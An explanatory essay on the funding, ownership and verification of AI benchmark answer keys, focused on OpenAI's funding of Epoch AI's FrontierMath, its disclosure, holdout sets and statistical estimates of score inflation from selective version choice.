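# Who should own, fund and verify the answer keys of AI capability benchmarks

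## What an answer key is and how a funder could affect a score

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as exam questions, programming jobs or problems from mathematical research, with a scoring rule. People use benchmarks to compare AI models. Every benchmark needs an answer key, which is the set of reference answers or the grading program that decides whether a model's response counts as correct. AI companies quote their benchmark scores when they release a new model. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes how customers, investors and regulators act on those scores, although customers and regulators cannot observe a model's abilities directly.

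Unlike a candidate in a school examination, at least one AI developer has commissioned the test its models take, owned it and held a copy of the answers. The issue became prominent with FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that the research organisation Epoch AI built with money from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) count the case among the warning signs that benchmarks have become a tool of power.

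### One problem, from its author to a percentage

In an invented example, a mathematician writes this problem: "A jeweller makes rings of twenty beads, choosing each bead from six colours. Two rings count as the same if one can be turned to match the other. How many different rings are there?" The answer in the key is 182,807,925,027,504.

A current benchmark would need a far harder problem, but the form is right. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) requires problems that are new and unpublished, with answers that a computer can check and that a model has less than a 1% chance of guessing. A fifteen-digit number easily meets the guessing requirement.

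The author sends the problem to the organisation building the benchmark, which pays a fee for it. A second mathematician checks the answer, looks for ambiguities and rates the difficulty. The organisation then adds the problem to a collection of, say, 300 and stores the statement and the answer on a server.

Next, somebody has to run a model on the problem. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a real procedure for this. The model receives the problem with a page of instructions, and it may reason at length and run Python code. It can use up to one million tokens, which are the word fragments that language models read and write. It must submit a short program that returns the answer. It earns one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong or missing one. If the model solves 75 of the 300 problems, the published score is 25%, and the bead problem accounts for a third of a percentage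 point.

The owner of a benchmark has legal rights over its problems, the funder pays for them, the custodian stores the answer key, and the verifier runs or checks the test. A university, a foundation, an institute and a testing laboratory could each fill one of these roles, or one company could fill all four by commissioning the problems, keeping the key and testing its own models. A self-reported score is a result that a developer measures on its own model and publishes itself. An independent re-run is a repeat of the test by a party that does not develop the model.

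Independence is a matter of degree, since an outside party may still have a conflict of interest. A conflict of interest is a tie that gives someone a reason to favour one result, whether or not it changes what they do. Dave and colleagues give the example of an evaluator that takes payment from the developers it evaluates, or sells them other services. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, has written a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum conditions for calling an outside evaluation independent.

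A private set is a group of unpublished benchmark problems, though some parties may hold copies. A holdout set is a group of problems that the custodian withholds from a named party, such as the funder, to test that party's models on unseen material. The bead problem could therefore be private and still be stored on the funder's server.

A key doesn't have to contain answers, either. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* collects questions that no mathematician has solved. One asks for a polynomial of degree 23 with a particular group of symmetries. Nobody had found such a polynomial when Epoch AI released the collection, but a program can quickly check a candidate. That program is the key, and it can be wrong by accepting a solution that lacks the mathematical achievement the problem's author had in mind.

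### Why the developers pay

Problems of this kind are expensive because few people can write them. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) gives a problem's power to tell good models apart as φ(θ − c)(1 − z), where θ is the problem's difficulty, c is the ability of the best current models, and z, between 0 and 1, is how far the problem has leaked or developers have tuned their models to it. The function φ peaks where θ equals c, because problems that every model solves, or that none solves, are useless for ranking them. As models improve, the builder has to keep buying harder problems from a shrinking pool of authors.

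Esposito and Zhang use pay records from micro1, a company that recruits professionals for AI training and evaluation work, as evidence of scarcity. These workers earned more per hour than in their main jobs, and the premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. The records cover law, medicine, engineering and finance, so they are only indirect evidence of the price of a mathematics problem.

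Prize money gives an idea of what it costs to get hard questions written. Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 expert questions made by the testing company Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. Scale AI reports a prize pool of $500,000, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. For the hardest tier of FrontierMath, mathematicians could earn $7,500 for each problem that OpenAI's model o4-mini could not solve, according to Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*. Thirty of them spent a weekend in Berkeley trying to write such problems and produced ten.

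Running the tests costs money too, especially when the model must carry out long tasks. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one academic project spent about $40,000 to test nine models on nine benchmarks once. Running every test eight times, to average out luck, would cost about $320,000.

A good benchmark benefits everyone, including people who contributed nothing to it, and economists expect markets to undersupply such goods. Foundations cover some of the cost, but developers have both the money to fund benchmarks and a use for them. They run benchmarks throughout development to see whether a model is improving, and they use the scores in marketing, according to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critical studies. Greg Burnham, Epoch AI's head of benchmarking, writes in *Are AI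 benchmarks doomed?* that it is "not crazy" to measure the benchmarking budget as a percentage of AI companies' revenue. By that measure, even a test costing millions of dollars would be a small expense.

### How a funder could shape the score

A funder that also develops models can get a better score in at least seven ways, most of which people could use while believing they are acting properly.

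A funder can influence the choice of problems. If its model is good at counting arguments and it asks for more problems like the bead ring, the model's score rises even though every problem is fair and every answer is correct. Esposito and Zhang think this is the more likely form of capture in practice, because whoever decides which abilities a test covers and when to retire old questions doesn't need to tamper with the scoring. A company may do this without bad faith, by asking for problems in the areas it is working on.

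*Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) shows how strong the effect can be. If two models each solve half of all tasks in a field, a test of only the tasks that the first solves and the second fails will give them 100% and 0%. The paper gives Humanity's Last Exam as a milder example. Its organisers kept only questions that five chosen models had failed, which put those five at a disadvantage against any newer model, presumably unintentionally.

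A more familiar way that access to the problems could affect a score is contamination, the presence of test problems or answers in a model's training data. Deliberately training on the key and then publishing the score as a fair result would be cheating. But contamination can also happen by accident, because developers train on enormous quantities of text and a file in the wrong folder can end up there. Scientific American reports that the mathematicians who wrote the hardest FrontierMath problems had to sign a nondisclosure agreement and communicate only through the encrypted app Signal, because ordinary e-mail might end up in a model's training data. The problem statements would be useful to a funder even without the answers. Its staff could solve the bead problem themselves, or write a hundred similar counting problems and train on those, which some would regard as legitimate preparation.

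Leaked answers can raise a score substantially. Eriksson and colleagues cite a test of OpenAI's GPT-4 on problems from a programming-contest website. The model regularly solved easy problems that had appeared before 5 September 2021 but none that appeared later. The answers had leaked through the public web, and no funder was involved.

A developer can also gain without training on the test, by using it as a development signal, meaning a score that helps it choose between versions of a model. Suppose it has twenty versions, each with a one-in-four chance of solving each of the 300 problems. They are equally good, but their scores will vary by luck, and the best will typically be near 30%. If the developer keeps that version and publishes that score, it has gained almost five points by luck. Choosing between versions on a test is ordinary engineering, but it is misleading to present the result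 as though the test had not been used to choose the model, and a team may do that without noticing.

A score also depends on the test conditions, meaning the computing budget, tools, prompts and surrounding software with which a model is run, and on the rule for counting a success. According to Hugging Face, performance on τ-bench, a test of AI agents, can fall from 60% in a single run to 25% when the agent has to succeed eight times out of eight. Developers frequently report scores obtained with nonstandard prompts, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), which makes controlled comparison difficult. A company that gives its own model a generous computing budget may honestly want to show what the model can do. Readers are misled only if a rival's score on the same chart comes from a smaller budget and nobody mentions it.

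A funder can also control disclosure without changing any answers. A contract may let the funder decide when the builder can name it, or what the builder can reveal about access to the key. Such clauses are common in commercial work and need not have a sinister purpose. But readers can't discount the score for a tie they don't know about, and the mathematicians who write the problems can't decide whether they want to work for that company. If the funding is disclosed a month after the score, readers have already formed an opinion.

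Selective reporting means publishing only the favourable results. A developer might run fifteen benchmarks and announce the best six, or a funder might have a contractual veto over what an outside verifier publishes. The practice is common enough that Dave and colleagues built it into their computer simulation of the AI industry, in which a model maker's published score on a benchmark can rise but never fall. Some selective reporting is calculated, and much of it probably comes from the habit of announcing good news, but the distortion is the same either way.

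Finally, somebody has to rule on disputed answers. In the bead problem, "turned" could include turning the ring over, but the key assumes that it does not. A model that assumes it does will answer 91,404,068,329,560, which is correct on that reading, and score zero. Such disputes are not rare. Epoch AI revised FrontierMath in June 2026 to deal with errors in 42% of its problems. A funder with access to the key will naturally study the problems its own model was marked wrong on and report the errors it finds there. Each correction may be right, but errors that lower only its rivals' scores will get less attention, so even honest corrections can bias the scores in the funder's favor.

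When the key is a person's judgement, a score can be biased even if nobody leaks anything. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) considers testing firms that also sell training data to developers. In its experiment, two language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stood in for the expert staff of two such firms. Each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers used each set of answers to train a separate copy of the same small model. Both judges then compared the two copies on 805 new queries. GPT-4o preferred the copy trained on its own answers 50.7% of the time, and Claude preferred its own 60.9% of the time. Each judge therefore favoured its own copy more often than the other judge did. The experiment doesn't show which judge was more accurate, and human experts may behave differently. There is also much less room for personal preference when the key is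 a single integer, as it can be in mathematics.

### Secret keys and public keys

Publishing the key would address many of these worries. Anyone could check the number of bead rings, notice the ambiguity and repeat the test. But public problems can enter the next model's training data, and the benchmark then measures memory. A secret key avoids this, but readers cannot check it. Wohnig and colleagues observe that secrecy gives authority to the curator, who alone controls access, updates and scoring.

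*IBIB* (2026) is a private benchmark that ranks eleven AI systems. Its authors all work for Iterate.ai, a company that sells such systems, and several of the products they rank belong to competitors. The paper discloses this conflict of interest and also lists "the unfalsifiability of a private corpus" among its most important disclosures. These disclosures do not give readers a way to check the ranking.

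Secrecy may not always make a score a better guide to quality. In the simulation by Dave and colleagues, moving from public to private problems narrowed the gap between benchmark scores and user satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. They present this as a hypothesis to test in the real industry, and a simulation of invented companies could not support a much stronger claim.

Esposito and Zhang propose keeping the live problems secret and publishing the methods, the authors' credentials, the checks for contamination and the rules of governance. In their model, openness about problems lowers a benchmark's validity and openness about procedure raises it. Both results follow directly from their assumptions, so the model clarifies the proposal but doesn't test it. FrontierMath already does some of what they propose. Epoch AI has published its instructions to the AI model being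 tested, its code and twelve of the 338 problems. Outsiders can learn from these how the test works, but they have to take the custodian's word on whether the answers to the other 326 problems are right and who has seen them.

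## The FrontierMath case: what OpenAI paid for, owned and could see

Nat Friedman, a technology investor and former head of GitHub, paid for a pilot version of FrontierMath. Epoch AI then approached several possible funders for a full benchmark and reached an agreement with OpenAI, which supplied money and technical expertise. Epoch AI disclosed most of this in a January 2025 statement, *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. By then the benchmark was more than two months old and OpenAI had advertised a record score on it.

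### How the funding came out

On 8 November 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues introduced FrontierMath, a collection of problems by more than 60 mathematicians. They included remarks by the Fields medallists Terence Tao and Timothy Gowers on how hard the research-level problems were. They had tested six leading models, including some of OpenAI's, and none solved more than 2% of the problems. They did not mention that OpenAI had paid for the work. The technology news site Ars Technica reported that the problems were kept unpublished so that AI companies couldn't train on them.

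On 20 December OpenAI presented its reasoning model o3 and reported that it had solved 25.2% of FrontierMath. The same day, Epoch AI uploaded a new version of its technical paper with an added footnote, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*: "We gratefully acknowledge OpenAI for their support in creating the benchmark." Readers could not have learned from this that OpenAI owned the problems and held most of the answers while it graded its own model, since "support" could have meant free use of OpenAI's models.

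In mid-January a contractor on the project complained about this on LessWrong, an online forum popular with people who work on AI. According to The Decoder's summary of the contractor's account, the mathematicians had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential, and most assumed that only Epoch AI would use their work. Many still didn't know about OpenAI's involvement after the o3 announcement.

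Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, apologised in a reply on the forum. He confirmed that OpenAI had "a large fraction" of the problems and solutions and disclosed a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train models on them. Meyer (2025) reported the exchange in Fortune on 21 January. The article's title, *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’*, quotes the AI critic Gary Marcus on the o3 presentation. Epoch AI published its full statement within days.

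### What the contract provided

OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 problems that form the core of FrontierMath. Epoch AI describes this as typical of commissioned work, and a company that orders test questions for its own engineers would expect to own them and see the answers. It is less typical for the same questions to serve as a public benchmark for the whole industry. OpenAI was the funder, the owner and one of two custodians, and it also acted as the verifier when it scored o3. Epoch AI was not involved in the o3 runs, according to its page for an earlier edition of the benchmark, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

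Epoch AI kept the right to test any company's models on the problems and to publish what it found. Without that right, OpenAI could have suppressed a disappointing result. Epoch AI has used the right against its funder's interest, giving o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, a score of 11% where OpenAI had reported 32%. The gap probably has more to do with test conditions than with access to the answer key.

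Epoch AI needs OpenAI's written agreement to share the questions or answers with anyone else. An engineer at OpenAI can therefore run the problems on each new version of a model, while an engineer at Google has to ask Epoch AI for a test and gets a score back. An outside mathematician who wanted to check the answer key would need OpenAI's consent. The restriction also makes it hard to publish problems that are no longer useful as tests. A commenter on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a forum essay from March 2025, regretted that the exclusive deal presumably prevented Epoch AI from publishing problems once every leading model could solve them. Readers could then have seen what such models can do. Epoch AI presumably had OpenAI's agreement to publish the twelve problems that are now public.

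The contract withheld from OpenAI the solutions to a holdout set of 50 problems, though OpenAI would own these problems too and would receive their statements. Epoch AI could then test OpenAI's models, and everyone else's, against answers that no developer had. In a conflict-of-interest statement that it later added to the launch announcement, Epoch AI specified that it would choose the 50 at random. This is a sensible precaution, because hand-picked problems might have been easier or harder than the rest, and a comparison between the two groups would then have meant little.

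The economist Paul Romer argues in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that this was a holdout set in name only. If Epoch AI can find mathematicians to solve the 50 problems, he writes, OpenAI can pay the same ones or others to do so. He compares OpenAI to a rich pupil who gets the exam questions early and hires tutors, and whose school calls this fair because a few of the questions came without model answers.

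Romer is right that the arrangement depended on OpenAI's restraint. Most FrontierMath problems take a specialist hours or days, so solving 50 of them would cost a company of OpenAI's size very little. But withholding the solutions does keep the official answers from entering a training set by accident. A company that wanted the answers anyway would have to obtain them deliberately, with help from mathematicians who might disclose the effort.

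Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly as a funder. Epoch asked before the November launch and got an answer shortly before OpenAI announced o3, six weeks after the launch. OpenAI may have had ordinary commercial reasons for the timing, but it had the most to gain from a good score, and it decided when readers could find out that it had paid for the test.

### Where the accounts differ

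Epoch AI's people gave different versions of some of these terms, and it took them several weeks to arrive at the final one.

Besiroglu and Epoch AI gave different accounts of whether the contract had stopped Epoch AI from telling the mathematicians about the sponsor. In his reply on the forum, Besiroglu blamed the contract for the late disclosure and regretted not having "pushed harder" for the freedom to be open, above all with the people writing the problems. A few days later, Epoch AI stated that the agreement had never prevented it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI's terms let Epoch AI say that much but not name OpenAI. In that case, Epoch AI was responsible for many contributors not knowing that there was an industry sponsor at all. Mathematicians who objected to working for any AI developer could have decided whether to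 contribute without knowing which company it was.

There was also confusion over the holdout set. In January, Besiroglu described it as an existing set that OpenAI had not seen. At about the same time, Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, wrote on Reddit that the organisation was still developing the set and could not vouch for OpenAI's 25% until it had done its own test. According to the official statement, Epoch AI was still "finalizing" the set, as Glazer had said, but OpenAI was going to receive the statements of all 50 problems, which contradicts both men on secrecy. Jason Rute, an AI researcher who defended Epoch AI in a debate among mathematicians on 26 January, still believed that OpenAI had never seen the holdout problems.

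Besiroglu wrote on Twitter on 20 December that the holdout set was independently funded. According to the January statement, OpenAI had commissioned those problems along with the others. Both could be true only if somebody else had paid for problems that OpenAI would own. Epoch AI's list of its larger donors and clients, *Funders*, includes a $70,000 grant from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation, for improvements to FrontierMath, but that grant dates from March 2025.

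A small organisation was negotiating, building and explaining a benchmark at the same time, and different people knew different things, so none of this looks deliberate. But each time, the earlier account was more reassuring than the corrected one, and outsiders had to press for the correction.

### The promise not to train

When o3 came out, the main safeguard against misuse of the answer key was a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train its models on the problems or solutions. Critics asked why the agreement was not in writing. A written agreement would have given Epoch AI something to enforce and an employee who knew of a breach something to cite, but it would not have let anyone outside OpenAI check whether the company was complying.

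The promise's wording was a bigger weakness than the lack of a signature. A promise not to train on a test still lets the developer use it to guide development. *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle*, another forum essay of January 2025, describes how that could work for a reasoning model. Suppose the model makes a hundred attempts at a problem. A second model, known as a process reward model, grades the individual steps, and the system keeps the attempt with the best grades. This helps only if the grader can recognise sound reasoning on very hard problems, and engineers need such problems with known answers to test whether it can. They could use FrontierMath to compare several graders and keep the one whose preferred attempts most often reached the right answer. The developer's score would then rise without any FrontierMath problem entering the training data, so it would have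 kept its promise. The essay adds that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether anything like this happened.

Some readers of the essay doubted that the advantage mattered much. One pointed out that OpenAI could set aside part of its own training problems for the same purpose, or hire mathematicians to write new ones. The author thought set-aside training problems would work less well but conceded that OpenAI could have hired the mathematicians. Commissioning FrontierMath came to much the same thing. The main difficulty is that OpenAI could use the same problems to guide its work and to advertise the result, while its competitors could do neither without going through Epoch AI.

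How often a developer can run the test also matters. A mathematician who had written problems for FrontierMath, or another participant in the same discussion, would have had little reason to worry about a private benchmark that Epoch AI ran once on each finished model, since engineers can learn little from a single score about which of their experiments worked. A company with its own copy can run the test after every experiment and keep the changes that work.

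OpenAI's access to the problems raises two worries that are easy to confuse. One is that OpenAI fitted its methods to these particular problems, which would make the published score too high. The other is that the problems helped OpenAI build a model that is better at mathematics, in which case the higher score would be largely deserved. An inflated score matters to people who want a reliable benchmark, but contributors who fear rapid AI progress and thought they were helping to monitor it have more reason to worry that they helped improve the model.

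OpenAI denied both. Nat McAleese, one of its researchers, wrote publicly in January 2025 that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 "at all". The timing partly supports him. OpenAI's December result apparently came from a 180-problem version of the benchmark, which Epoch AI dates to 26 November 2024, only 24 days before the announcement. But an earlier version existed by 22 October, and two months is long enough to make many development decisions. McAleese's denial also covers only those two models. In March 2025 the contributor who regretted the exclusive deal thought it likely that OpenAI was by then using the benchmark to guide its work, at least indirectly, but offered no evidence.

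### Who objected, and to what

The contributors who felt misled have the strongest complaint, because Epoch AI has accepted it. They had taken elaborate care to keep their problems away from AI companies, but OpenAI was receiving them all along. *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* argues that some of them would have declined the work if they had known, because they didn't want to help a developer build more capable models.

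Not all the contributors were misled. One mathematician replied to the essay that anybody reading between the lines could tell the project had an industry sponsor, and that OpenAI was the obvious guess. The mathematician had drafted an e-mail to withdraw, never sent it, and was glad in hindsight to have stayed. Contributors could guess the truth, but guessing is a poor substitute for being told, and people with fewer connections in the field would have been less likely to guess correctly.

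Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, objected more to how the benchmark was described than to its funding. He had told the journal Science that if AI got anywhere on these problems, it was "game over for mathematicians". OpenAI then announced a score of 25.2%, and Buzzard learned that roughly a quarter of the problems were at the level of student competitions or undergraduate courses. He felt tricked into advertising what he now called a publicity stunt. The remarks by Tao and Gowers at the launch likewise referred to the research-level problems they had been shown, which were not typical of the whole collection. Readers couldn't tell from OpenAI's single figure how many of the easier problems its model had solved.

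Buzzard was writing in a discussion among users of Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Ericson and Rute (2025) had opened the discussion, in *Open open benchmarks*, by asking what mathematicians should do next. Lars Ericson wanted them to build their own tests, free of nondisclosure agreements, and admitted that there would be no money in it. Joseph Myers, who works on Lean's library of mathematics, attributed the anger to different habits. Mathematicians publish their methods and thank their funders by name, while AI companies often announce results in a blog post or a video, sometimes with no paper. He preferred competitions in which the organisers run the models themselves, without internet access, on problems they use only once and never give to the developers.

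Rute thought people were being far too hard on Epoch AI. He pointed out that until recently nearly all benchmarks were public, so any company could have trained on them, and everyone relied on assurances from OpenAI and Google that they tried not to. He saw no reason to dismiss the same assurances because OpenAI had received the problems early. He also warned that volunteers' benchmarks tend to contain more mistakes than paid ones, and disclosed that he had conflicts of interest as an AI researcher.

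His comparison is fair for contamination but works less well for competition between companies. A public benchmark gives every developer the same opportunity to cheat, so a suspicious reader can discount all their scores equally. Only OpenAI had that opportunity with FrontierMath, and until January 2025 outsiders didn't know that they should discount its score but not Google's.

Other people objected only to the concealment, not to the money or the access. One wrote in a comment on the essay about the lessons of the affair that an organisation concerned with AI safety may take a developer's money as long as it doesn't claim otherwise. The commenter also thought it natural for Epoch AI to want companies to run its benchmark, because getting the best out of a model can cost more than a small non-profit can afford.

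Marcus and Romer were the harshest of the well-known critics. Marcus told Fortune that OpenAI should reveal its business arrangements with Epoch AI and say whether it had trained on the material, directly or indirectly, or on variations of it. He thought people should stop taking the company seriously if it would not. OpenAI had not answered Fortune's question about training when the article appeared. Romer went further and attacked Glazer's published opinion that OpenAI's score was legitimate and that the company had no incentive to lie. He argued that a scientist's career ends when a lie is discovered, whereas a company in a winner-take-all market only needs people to believe its lie until its competitors are gone.

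That is a reason to distrust technology companies in general, but Romer had no evidence that OpenAI had lied about o3. He also predicted that OpenAI would never let Glazer independently assess the model. Epoch AI has since tested OpenAI's models many times and published some results unfavorable to the company.

### What Epoch AI promised and what it did

In its January statement, Epoch AI promised to make information about industry funding and data access available to all contributors before they took part, and to publish such arrangements without being asked. It also promised to contact existing contributors individually.

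Epoch AI's next big project was Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems that mathematicians at a meeting in Berkeley helped write. Epoch AI had announced in its January statement that OpenAI was commissioning harder problems, so the sponsor was public knowledge before the meeting. Scientific American's report also mentioned the commission. It is harder to establish from outside whether every contributor read the terms before agreeing.

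OpenAI has less access to Tier 4 than to the original problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a report on tests of GPT-5 Pro and other models, OpenAI has 28 of the 48 private problems with their solutions, and Epoch AI withholds both the statements and the solutions of the other 20. This largely meets Romer's objection, since OpenAI can't hire mathematicians to solve problems it has never received. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the same division for Tier 4 and adds the figures for Tiers 1–3, the original set of 300 problems minus the ten public ones.

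| Private problems before June 2026 | Total | Statements OpenAI has | Solutions OpenAI has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 290 | 290 | 237 |
| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 28 |

In Tiers 1–3, Epoch AI withholds 53 solutions, three more than it promised. The corrected edition of June 2026 dropped twelve problems, so these numbers will have changed a little.

Epoch AI has to send even the 20 withheld problems to OpenAI's computers when it tests an OpenAI model on them. For one run of GPT-5.2 Pro, it entered the problems by hand on the ChatGPT website after technical trouble with its usual software. Epoch AI does not send the solutions, but keeping the questions secret depends on OpenAI not looking for them among its users' messages. The same applies to every developer that runs its own model. Other companies can run a freely downloadable model, so Epoch AI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 through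 another company's servers for data security.

Epoch AI has mostly kept its word on disclosure, but the level of detail varies. Its newsletter reports on OpenAI's records state how many problems the company holds. The main page for the current edition states only that OpenAI funded the work and has exclusive access to "a subset", and links to a conflict-of-interest statement for the details. Epoch AI's overview page, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, has only the line "This project is supported by OpenAI", which is hardly more informative than the footnote of December 2024. The statement under the launch announcement is precise about ownership and the 50 withheld solutions, but it covers only the first 300 problems and still refers to an "upcoming version" of the benchmark, dated with the placeholder XX-XX-25.

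Epoch AI has also disclosed work for OpenAI's competitors. In 2025, xAI paid it to test Grok 4 and supplied computing credits. Epoch AI reported that it had signed no nondisclosure agreement and would publish every result. Its *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities* repeats that it kept full editorial control over the work. Epoch AI published Grok 4's Tier 4 score of 2%, which was partly the result of network failures.

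Google DeepMind hired Epoch AI in 2026 to test its AI co-mathematician, a research system. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes a blind procedure in which Epoch AI's staff entered the problems and collected the answers. The developers never saw the problems or the system's work on them, so they could not tune the system to the questions. They did set the test conditions, however, and put no limit on how much computing the system could use. The system solved 23 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, a record at the time.

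OpenAI has remained a client of Epoch AI, which lists two engagements with it in 2026 besides the original commission. One concerns the checking program for the unsolved questions in FrontierMath: Open Problems. The other is an audit of the FrontierMath data, and Epoch AI deserves credit for publicly listing a funder's involvement in such work. The list gives nearly every donor's gift to the dollar, but not the value of OpenAI's contracts. Coefficient Giving alone has given about $48 million since 2022, so Epoch AI probably doesn't depend on OpenAI to survive, but outsiders can't be sure how much the relationship is worth to it without the contract sums.

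The same page discloses that Epoch AI invests part of its reserves in AI and semiconductor stocks. Besiroglu has left to help run Mechanize, a startup that makes benchmarks and training data for AI developers, but he still advises Epoch AI on research. Both ties are conflicts of interest in the ordinary sense, though neither is scandalous in a small field where people often change jobs.

### Did access to the key raise OpenAI's scores?

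The withheld problems offer the only direct evidence of whether OpenAI tuned its models to the problems it holds. If it had, the models should do better on those than on the rest. On Tier 4 they have done worse. GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems over two runs, and five of them were among the 20 that OpenAI had not received. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* gives GPT-5.2 Pro 18% on the problems OpenAI holds and 50% on the others. For GPT-5.4 Pro the figures were 25% and 55%. On Tiers 1–3, however, GPT-5.4 Pro did better where OpenAI has the solutions, scoring 52% against 42%. Epoch AI found neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences statistically significant, and with only 20 withheld problems on Tier 4 and 53 on Tiers 1–3, a moderate advantage could easily go unnoticed.

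The Tier 4 figures are reassuring but odd, because having the answers can't make a model worse. Apart from luck, the most likely explanation is that the 20 withheld problems are easier on average. If so, OpenAI's models could have gained something from the other 28 without the comparison showing it. On Tiers 1–3, OpenAI has the statements of all the problems, so the comparison can show only what the solutions added. If the company had used the statements to decide what to work on, its models' scores would have improved on both groups of problems.

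All these results also come from models much later than o3. They can't settle whether o3's 25.2% score in December 2024 was sound, because no finished holdout set existed then. Newer models are unlikely to help either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on Tier 4, and a model that solves nearly every problem will do equally well on both groups, whatever its developer has seen.

One case isn't enough to tell how common such contracts are. This one became public because a contractor complained, and a similar contract would have stayed unknown if its contractors had kept quiet. The case does show that a respected non-profit, with no evident wish to deceive anyone, could accept terms that left outsiders unable to judge a headline score. It doesn't show whether the score was inflated, because there is no o3 built by an otherwise identical OpenAI without the answer key to compare it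 with.

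## What statistics and incentive models predict

Simple arithmetic shows that a developer with access to an answer key could gain several points through luck and repeated testing, even if no test problem enters the training data. A gain of that size is usually too small to detect with a small holdout set.

### Luck and the best of ten

If a model has probability p of solving each of a benchmark's n problems, its score will differ from p by chance. The typical size of that difference, the standard error, is √(p(1 − p)/n). FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3 had 290 private problems before June 2026. For a model with a 50% chance of solving each one, the standard error is √(0.25/290) = 0.029, or 2.9 percentage points, so its score will land between 44% and 56% about 95% of the time. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) says that the literature on AI testing has largely ignored such calculations, which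 are routine in other sciences.

The formula assumes that the problems are independent. If a tester asks the same question several times and counts each attempt as independent, the correct standard error can be more than three times what the formula gives, according to *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for these calculations. Several FrontierMath problems by one author on one technique would also make the formula's standard error too small, though probably by less.

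If the developer publishes the best score of ten equally good versions, that score will be about 4.5 points too high on average. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the standard deviation here is 2.9 points (1.54 × 2.9 = 4.5). On new problems, the chosen version would average 50%.

This calculation is too pessimistic because it assumes that the ten versions have independent luck. Versions of one model tend to fail on the same problems, and a developer gains nothing by choosing between identical scores. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, split each version's luck into a part it shares with the other versions and a part of its own. Only the second part inflates the best score, so if the scores have a correlation of ρ, the inflation is multiplied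 by √(1 − ρ).

| Versions tested | Inflation if independent | If ρ = 0.46 | If ρ = 0.92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 points | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 7.4 | 5.4 | 2.1 |

Both values of ρ come from variants of the Chinese model Qwen2.5. The lower one applies if the luck lies in which questions the test contains. The higher one, which comes from only one of the two tests used, applies if the luck lies in which subjects the test covers. Outsiders can't determine ρ for a developer's private versions, and they don't know how many there were. Yang and Chen therefore calculate how many hidden attempts a developer could have made before chance could explain its published lead. They compare the result with 27, the number of versions that Meta privately tested before one release. They also found that 391 of 394 leads between neighbours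 on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, were too small to distinguish from chance even if no developer had picked its best version.

The effect is similar when rankings are based on users' votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports a simulation in which testing 20 private versions added about 50 points to the best rating on Chatbot Arena.

Choosing the version on one half of the problems and reporting its score on the other half removes the bias. It also raises the standard error from 2.9 to 4.2 points, because the published score then uses only 145 problems.

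### What 50 held-out problems can detect

A custodian who suspects that a developer has tuned its model to the problems the developer holds can compare the model's score on those problems with its score on a holdout set. With n₁ visible and n₂ held-out problems, the gap between the scores has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)), where p is the share of problems the model solves. When OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath, it received solutions to 250 problems, and solutions to 50 were withheld. For a model that solves 25% of the problems, the standard error is √(0.1875 × 0.024) = 0.067, or 6.7 percentage points.

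By the usual convention, a gap is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which is about 13 points here. The true advantage must be about 2.8 standard errors, or 19 points, for the custodian to have an 80% chance of finding a significant gap. A model with a real ability of 25% would therefore need to score about 44% on the visible problems before the test became reliable. If the true advantage were five points, the custodian would find a significant gap about 12% of the time, compared with 5% for an entirely honest developer.

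GPT-5.4 Pro's ten-point gap on Tiers 1–3 has a standard error of 7.6 points, with 237 problems in one group and 53 in the other. The result is therefore compatible with anything from a five-point disadvantage to a 25-point advantage.

Adding visible problems would hardly help, because 50 held-out problems would leave an error of 6.1 points even if the number of visible ones were unlimited. Splitting the 300 problems equally between visible and held-out would reduce the error to 5.0 points. To detect a five-point advantage with 80% power, the custodian would need nearly 1,200 problems in each group. The two groups together would cost about $18 million at $7,500 per problem, the most that mathematicians could earn for one in the hardest tier of FrontierMath.

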